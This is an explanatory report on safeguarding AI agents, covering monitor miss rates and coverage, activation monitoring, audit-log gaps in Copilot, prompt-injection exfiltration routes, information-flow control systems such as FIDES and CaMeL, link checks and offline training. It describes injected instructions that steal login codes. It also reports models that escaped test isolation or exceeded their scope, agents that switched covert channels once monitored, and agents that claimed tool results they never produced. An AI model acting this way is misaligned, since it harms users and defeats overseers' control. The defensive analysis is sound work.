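By August 2026, Anthropic had restored some of the context missing from the classifier's input. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before an action that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before the agent uploads code. It still does not receive the agent's own account of events.

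Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after such changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Both rates cover attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and others it had withheld. On the withheld attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked from.

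The August study with 1,053 paid testers allows a closer comparison of the classifier with human reviewers, because Anthropic reported how often the two disagreed as well as the overall rate at which each blocked the dangerous commands. The rest of this table can be derived from those figures.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

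Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers blocked about 5% of the commands that got past the classifier and about 15% of those it caught, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A careful reviewer might add more than these testers did, but a hurried one seems to add very little.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but with more uncertainty. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Deleting rows from a company's live database would count. A model graded the sessions. People who choose auto mode may also use Claude for different work, so we can't attribute the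 whole difference to the classifier.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, or about two in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set, so there was hardly anything left for the classifier to catch. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what checking actions can achieve, since Codex's review mode cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that mode.

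These figures all concern Claude Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People do other kinds of work in those apps.

### Harm outside the inspected channel

A monitor's false-negative rate applies only to what it inspects. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system takes 100 harmful actions, 80 through a monitored channel and 20 through unmonitored ones. With a 5.7% miss rate, the monitor misses about 4.6 of the 80 (80 × 0.057). The 20 unmonitored actions also get through, for a total of about 25, and would do so even if the monitor caught everything it inspected.

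If c is the share of harmful actions that pass through the inspected channel and m is the monitor's miss rate, then

share that gets through = c × m + (1 − c)

The table applies this to 100 harmful actions, using the two miss rates from Anthropic's original tests.

| Actions in the inspected channel | Perfect monitor | 5.7% miss rate | 17% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 get through | 25 | 34 |
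| 90 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | 17 |

If a monitor covers 80% of harmful actions and misses 5.7% of those, halving the miss rate would stop about two more of every 100 harmful actions. Extending the monitor to half of the actions it doesn't cover would stop about nine more. At this coverage, missed actions outnumber uncovered ones only when the miss rate exceeds 25%, so a developer with a fairly good classifier will usually gain more by finding out what bypasses it than by improving it.

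Claude Code's true coverage could be much higher than 80%, because Anthropic chose the exempt actions for their low risk. Coverage was only 10% for the monitor that read just the inbox summary, so even a perfect version would miss 90% of harmful outputs if each output were equally likely to cause harm.

The calculation assumes a fixed split between channels, which is more realistic for accidents than for deliberate evasion. A model trying to avoid detection could favour outputs that the monitor cannot read. Evaluators therefore have to identify those outputs when they run a *control evaluation*, which tests whether safeguards would hold if the model itself worked against them.

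### Reasoning and internal states

Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which reports that a monitor can be far more effective when it reads a model's written reasoning than when it reads only actions and outputs.

The two companies use their monitors for different jobs. Claude Code's classifier decides whether the user authorised an action, and the agent's opinion about that is mostly a distraction. A monitor that looks for bad intentions needs evidence of why the agent acted. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test may be tidying up or hiding a fault. The command is the same in both cases, but the reasoning might reveal which it was. Anthropic calls the approaches complementary, since a check on actions can still catch a harmful call when the reasoning conceals its purpose.

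A developer with access to the model's internals has a further option, which is to read its activations. Tatsat and Shater average these over the last 32 tokens before a decision. They then pass the result through a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If z is that list, a simple classifier estimates the chance that the next step requires a tool:

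P(tool needed) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The researchers trained two classifiers on records of multi-step tasks, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 27B. One estimates whether a step needs a tool, and the other sorts the coming tool call into low, medium or high risk. The estimate of tool need was stronger and more stable than the estimate of risk.

Monitoring a model's activations could help with agents that report results from tools they never ran. An ordinary log of tool calls has no entry for a skipped call, but if the activations indicate that a step needs a tool and the agent is about to answer without using one, the software could pause for review.

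The risk estimate is crude. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to label the training data, counting lookups as mostly low risk, limited creation or writing as medium, and logins, outgoing messages and dangerous commands as high. An email would count as high risk whether it went to the right client or the wrong one. A company could use the estimate to decide which calls to examine more closely, but it would need another way to check the recipient.

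A simpler classifier on the raw activations predicted better. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the features because a reviewer can look up which ones triggered a warning, which matters in a bank that has to explain its decisions. To find out which features the classifier depends on, they set some to zero and ran it again. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that those features cause the model to call a tool. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't read its activations, so this kind of monitoring is mainly available to developers and users of open-weight models.

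### The outlook for monitoring

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

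This finding is about the systems being monitored, so better coverage alone won't reverse it. A company could give a monitor every tool call and every line of reasoning and still learn less from them than it would have from an older model's. For the same reason, a developer who wants to rely on a miss rate needs to measure it again for each new model. Anthropic's 17% describes the Claude models that produced those 52 actions.

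UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* includes audits before deployment and investigations after incidents in oversight, as well as monitoring during use. An investigation depends on what somebody recorded at the time of the incident.

### A gap in Copilot's audit log

An *audit log* records who did what and when. According to Microsoft, an audit record for Copilot contains the user, the time, the application, and every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed to produce its answer. The record can also show that Copilot detected a prompt injection in one of those resources. Messages appear only as identification numbers, labeled as prompts or responses. Someone reading the record could see that Copilot opened a salary file but not what it told the user about salaries. Microsoft keeps the text of the conversation in separate compliance records.

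The list of files was unreliable for part of 2025, and probably longer. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how Zack Korman found, while testing a product for the security-training company, that Copilot could summarise a file without the log recording the access. This happened when Copilot's answer didn't link to the file. A user could cause this deliberately, but Korman first did so by accident, so other users had probably produced incomplete records without meaning to.

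The pattern suggests that Copilot's logging relied partly on the references in the written answer. If so, a formatting choice determined whether a file access was logged. An employee about to join a competitor could have learned what was in confidential documents, and a later investigation might have found no record of it.

Korman reported the problem in early July 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 17 August. The company rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had already shown the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

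Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it. The audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed, which is decent evidence that the fix works for new requests. The fix doesn't correct older records, so a company investigating a leak from before the fix can't treat a missing entry as proof that nobody read the file.

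Administrators' actions can also be missing from logs. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not appear in the log, although Microsoft's documentation listed those changes as recorded. A security team can check for such gaps by performing each documented action and looking for its log entry.

### Response text in Claude Code's telemetry

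*Telemetry* is data that software sends out about its own operation. Companies can export it from Claude Code to track usage, costs and tool activity. It had no event for the text of the model's responses until Anthropic added one in June 2026. According to Anthropic's release note, the new event hides the text unless the company has chosen to log it.

If the company hasn't chosen a setting, the event follows its existing setting for users' prompts. A company that already logged prompts would therefore start collecting responses when it upgraded, unless it opted out. An administrator who missed the note might not realise that the logs now contained whatever Claude had quoted from customer records or private code.

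Adding the response to the record of tool activity lets a company compare an agent's claim that it ran the tests with the commands it issued. From tool activity alone, the company could see that no tests had run, but not that the agent had told the developer they had.

Keeping more records also creates legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning about Copilot from the law firm Redgrave. If a log shows that an assistant opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if the assistant only accessed them briefly during a search. A company that logs everything may have to search and protect all of it, so it has a reason to decide in advance which records an investigator would need and how long to keep them.

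## Restricting what an output can do

Developers can limit what an output can do. Unlike a monitor, which has to detect a harmful action before blocking it, such a limit works even if nobody notices the danger. For example, an assistant without a tool for deleting email can't delete any, however persuasive a prompt injection is.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with outsiders. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the theft even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

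Each choice limits the assistant in a different way. An assistant without access to private data can research topics on the web but can't answer questions about the user's inbox. One that never sees untrusted text can't read email from strangers, and one that can't communicate with outsiders can't browse or send messages. AI companies usually restrict communication. Willison has collected dozens of leaks and says the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by closing the route the data took. Users who connect tools from several companies don't get this protection, since no single company controls the combination.

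Willison is suspicious of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Closing a route avoids this weakness, as long as the route is really closed. Copilot's code interpreter, for example, officially had no network access, but Cato's researchers broke its isolation.

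The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but other harms don't require all three. In one of Willison's examples, an email contains instructions for an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant that can't send email can't forward the messages, but it can still delete them.

| Harm | Needs private data? | Needs untrusted text? | Needs outside communication? |
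|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals a login code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker has emails deleted | No, only a tool that can delete | Yes | No |
| An attacker distorts a summary | No | Yes | No |
| The model deletes something by mistake | No, only a tool that can delete | No | No |

Mistakes like the last one happen in practice. OpenAI describes a coding agent whose commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to force-quit every process its account was allowed to stop. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the command sent nothing off the computer. When OpenAI replayed the situation, its improved monitoring missed this action, which OpenAI judged to be low severity.

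Willison also cites a broader rule from a paper on secure agent design, which says that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. This would prevent the deletion as well as the theft. But if applied crudely, it would leave an assistant unable to do much after reading one email from a stranger.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* applies the rule more selectively by tracking where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that adapts it for AI agents.

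Each piece of data has a label with two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. The software then works as follows:

1. When a tool reads data, the software attaches a label to it.
2. When the model uses several pieces of data, the software combines their labels. The result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result.
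3. Whatever the model writes receives the combined label.
4. Before a consequential tool call, the software checks that the call depends only on trusted data.
5. Before data leaves, the software checks that everyone who would receive it may read it.
6. If a check fails, the software refuses the call and tells the model, which can try something else.

For two pieces of data x and y, the rule for readers is

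readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. None of these steps requires the software to judge whether a text looks malicious.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to chart this week's email and add her company's logo to the chart, and gives the logo's address on the company's public website. One of the emails is from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to load an image from the stranger's server, with Maya's latest login code, taken from an email from her bank, in the image's address.

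| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's request and the logo's address | Yes | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | No | Maya and the stranger |
| The bank's email | No | Maya and the bank |
| Anything the model writes after reading both emails | No | Maya |

If the model follows the instruction, the image address it writes has the label in the last row. Loading the image would send the address to the stranger, who is not an allowed reader, so the software blocks it. Unfortunately, the software also blocks the logo, because the model wrote the logo's address after reading the emails too, and the software can't detect that the emails didn't influence it.

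FIDES avoids this by hiding the emails from the main model, which sees only placeholders such as "email 1" and "email 2". The model can still write a plan to count the emails by date, draw the chart and add the logo. Since the model hasn't read anything untrusted or private, the logo's address remains trusted and public, and the image loads.

Some tasks, such as summarising the emails, require a model to read them. For these, FIDES uses a second model that has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in another placeholder, with the labels of the emails it came from. Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. An injection can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with an instruction for the second model to leave the summary empty.

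By default, FIDES treats the reply to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. This is unsafe in Maya's chat window, because displaying a reply can send an image request to a stranger's server. FIDES can check replies too, but the developer has to realise that displaying one may have consequences. For Maya's chart, the renderer would have to check the label of every image address before loading the image.

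Sometimes the main model also has to learn something from an untrusted email before it can choose the next step. If Maya asks the assistant to create a calendar event when someone requests a meeting, the model must know whether anyone has. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, so the answer can't contain a malicious instruction. But if a developer allows such answers about private data to reach outsiders, twenty of them could reveal a six-digit login code, because they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. The developer would therefore also have to limit the number of answers.

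The labels don't cover every kind of leak. Someone who can see which tools an assistant calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data behind those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would block too many ordinary tasks. Their guarantee also excludes leaks through timing and the size of network messages.

### How CaMeL plans around untrusted text

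Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a small program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't send instructions back to the planner. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.

This protects the steps of the plan, but not necessarily the values used in them. Suppose the plan is to email a report to the address in a colleague's note. An attacker who can edit the note can change the recipient without changing any of the steps. CaMeL therefore records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks them before each tool call. A rule could then block sending the report to an address from a note that outsiders can edit.

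*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. In 2026, researchers extended the approach in several ways. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to groups of agents, where a database agent might pass an injection to the coordinating agent. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal way to write rules about the order of events, so software can check a plan before running it.

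*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. The survey also lists memory updates among the actions that untrusted data should not control. Such a check could have stopped Copilot from saving the note requested on a malicious web page.

### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

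Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Each attack was meant to make the assistant pursue one of 36 other goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 20 against one that first discarded the tools it didn't need. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its label checks off and none with them on.

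AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, and the researchers reached zero by reclassifying them after a manual review. Across the tests, one reason they reclassified cases was that the attack had only changed some text, without changing the assistant's actions or leaking private data. A misleading summary could fit that description. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but some may still have misled the user.

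The researchers also labelled a kind of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. The experiment is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are correct, but it provides little information about how often a company would get them right.

The table shows how many tasks the assistants completed when nobody attacked them. The last column gives the share of tasks that can be done with the same steps whatever the emails or files contain. Costa and colleagues expect FIDES to complete all of these tasks with an ideal model.

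| Type of task | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Tasks with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 95% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 90% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 56% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 57% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% | 75% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary assistant with the same checks. But a company considering FIDES would probably compare it with the unprotected assistant it already has, and FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks than that. The researchers call this loss "modest", which seems to understate it for the GPT-4o version.

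Better models should recover part of the loss. GPT-4o often confused the placeholders or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the ordinary assistant with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better still. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects CaMeL's drawbacks to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

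A better model won't recover the rest, because many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. A prompt injection works the same way, and the checks can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one. The company could have a person approve such payments, but security would then depend again on how carefully people read approval requests.

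Hiding data can also lead to poorly informed decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the assistant to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The assistant saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the assistant broke no rule, but a description such as "rent" might have led a careful person to a different decision.

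### Checking a link before opening it

Link checks are a narrower restriction that needs no labels. OpenAI has used one since December 2023, when ChatGPT began checking whether an image was safe before displaying it (Willison, 2023). OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a more general version, which applies when an agent opens a page or loads an image automatically.

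OpenAI considered an allow-list of well-known websites but found two problems. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, much as Bing and Teams passed on requests in the Copilot leaks. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people could get used to clicking through them without reading.

The company instead checks whether the exact address is already public. A separate program crawls the web like a search engine, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts, and records the addresses it finds. An agent can automatically open any address in this index. If an address isn't there, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. An image address containing Maya's login code would almost certainly fail the check, because nobody else would have published it.

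OpenAI applies a related mechanism, Safe Url, to pages visited in its Atlas browser and to searches by Deep Research. OpenAI says that when Safe Url detects that information from a conversation would go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Showing the information is better than showing a box with only a website's name, though most users would not understand a long string of encoded data.

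Many legitimate links will fail the check too. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and a private document or personal booking link should never be in it. Users would see warnings for some of these links, so OpenAI's method reduces habitual clicking but doesn't eliminate it.

OpenAI promises only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. The page at a public address can still contain lies or a prompt injection. An attacker may also learn something from which public page an agent opens, as Paul's test with Claude's page-fetching tool showed. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeated visits to the same address within a session, which would reduce such leaks but not end them. It also raises the concern that some of OpenAI's product teams may not know about the check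 or may fail to use it.

Other software can request a link without going through the agent's check. Willison (2024) describes how chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone posts to show a title and a picture. An assistant that posts a link in a chat can therefore leak data without opening the link itself. Developers can switch off these previews for messages that their software posts to Slack. A check inside the assistant also wouldn't cover the background software that opened Copilot's saved files in ReLeak.

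### Training and testing without the internet

AI companies can restrict models more during training and testing, because no customer is waiting for a live search result. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI announced this cutoff in October after a series of incidents. In one incident, on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in a network configuration and contacted an outside chatbot, according to 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*.

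OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes isolation the main protection during research and puts more weight on monitoring once employees begin to use a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research job themselves, which halts the model's output within 35 seconds. An agent can do a good deal in that time, so a manual stop limits the damage from an escape more than it prevents one.

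Models still need to practise finding information and using websites. 程 explains that OpenAI therefore collected a large number of web pages and built an offline version of the web for models to search. This took extra work, and stored pages can't fully reproduce how a live website responds to a form or a purchase, so a model may behave differently when it first uses a live site.

OpenAI also used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of protected virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. It describes two agents that exchanged signals through the speed of shared hardware, then switched to shared storage after OpenAI began monitoring the first method. Lampson described both kinds of channel in 1973, and his doubt that anyone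 could list every channel looks well founded.

Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations in October, as Southern reported. This prevents incidents like the Philadelphia police tip. If Claude had filled in and submitted the form on a stored copy of the page, the mistake would have reached only the people who ran the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a security exercise in which UK AISI, an outside tester, had deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

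A system meant to be offline can also be connected to the internet without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

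### Comparing the costs

Each restriction prevents some useful work and takes effort to maintain.

| Restriction | Lost features | Extra work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing part of the trifecta | Email from strangers, private files or outside messages | Reviewing every combination of tools | An exit nobody knew about |
| Information-flow control | Tasks where an outsider's text must decide the next step | Labelling data and writing rules for each tool | A wrong label, or an output that nobody checks |
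| Link checks | Automatic access to new, private or personal pages | Maintaining an index and adding the check to each product | Information in the choice of page, or a fetch by other software |
| Network isolation | Live websites and online services | Building and testing an offline environment | A configuration error or a shared component |

Wrong labels can make an assistant too restrictive or too trusting. If an email's label lists only the sender and recipient when many others are authorised to read it, the assistant will refuse to share it with people who should see it. Costa and colleagues inferred readers from the addresses on an email and acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Labels that make the assistant too trusting are more dangerous. If a colleague forwards a stranger's message, the mail system can confirm the colleague's address, but a label based on that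 address would mark the stranger's text as trusted.

A company could run a prompt-injection filter on untrusted documents and upgrade the labels of those that pass. This would let the assistant do more, but the protection would again depend on how many attacks the filter misses. Costa and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such upgrades.

How much work a developer or user can put into these restrictions also varies. OpenAI can spend months building an offline web because training models is its business. A small business that connects an assistant to its email is unlikely to label its data or write rules for each tool, but it can remove tools it doesn't need. Most small businesses should probably start there.

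### Combining restrictions with monitoring

Monitoring can reveal that a restriction has failed when everyone believes it is working, as with the isolation in Anthropic's four incidents. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

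The long delay also shows why Anthropic wanted a faster check. It has since added a classifier to its own tests that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier blocks a tool call, it also ends the task and alerts a person. In a review of other internal tests, Anthropic found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

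OpenAI also combines the two approaches. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring to examine a model's internal activity at every token, with automated investigators to follow up on possible problems.

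Restrictions can in turn make monitoring easier by reducing the number of channels. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 harmful actions pass through a monitored channel and 20 do not. With a 5.7% miss rate, about 25 get through. If the developer closes the unmonitored channels that carry 15 of the 20, and this blocks those 15 actions, about 10 get through.

| What happens to the 15 actions | Missed by the monitor | Through channels still unmonitored | Total |
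|---|---|---|---|
| They stop | 80 × 0.057 ≈ 4.6 | 5 | about 10 |
| They move to the monitored channel | 95 × 0.057 ≈ 5.4 | 5 | about 10 |

Even if an attacker switches to the monitored channel every time, the total falls by more than half. It would fall less if the attacker could switch to the unmonitored channels that remain open.

This suggests restricting outputs that are hard to inspect and monitoring the ones that users need. An inbox assistant usually doesn't need to load images from unknown servers or permanently delete emails, so its developer can remove both abilities. The assistant may need to send email, but a classifier or a person can check the recipient and attachments. These restrictions don't prevent misleading summaries, which require no forbidden tool or outside connection, so someone still has to compare some summaries with the emails.
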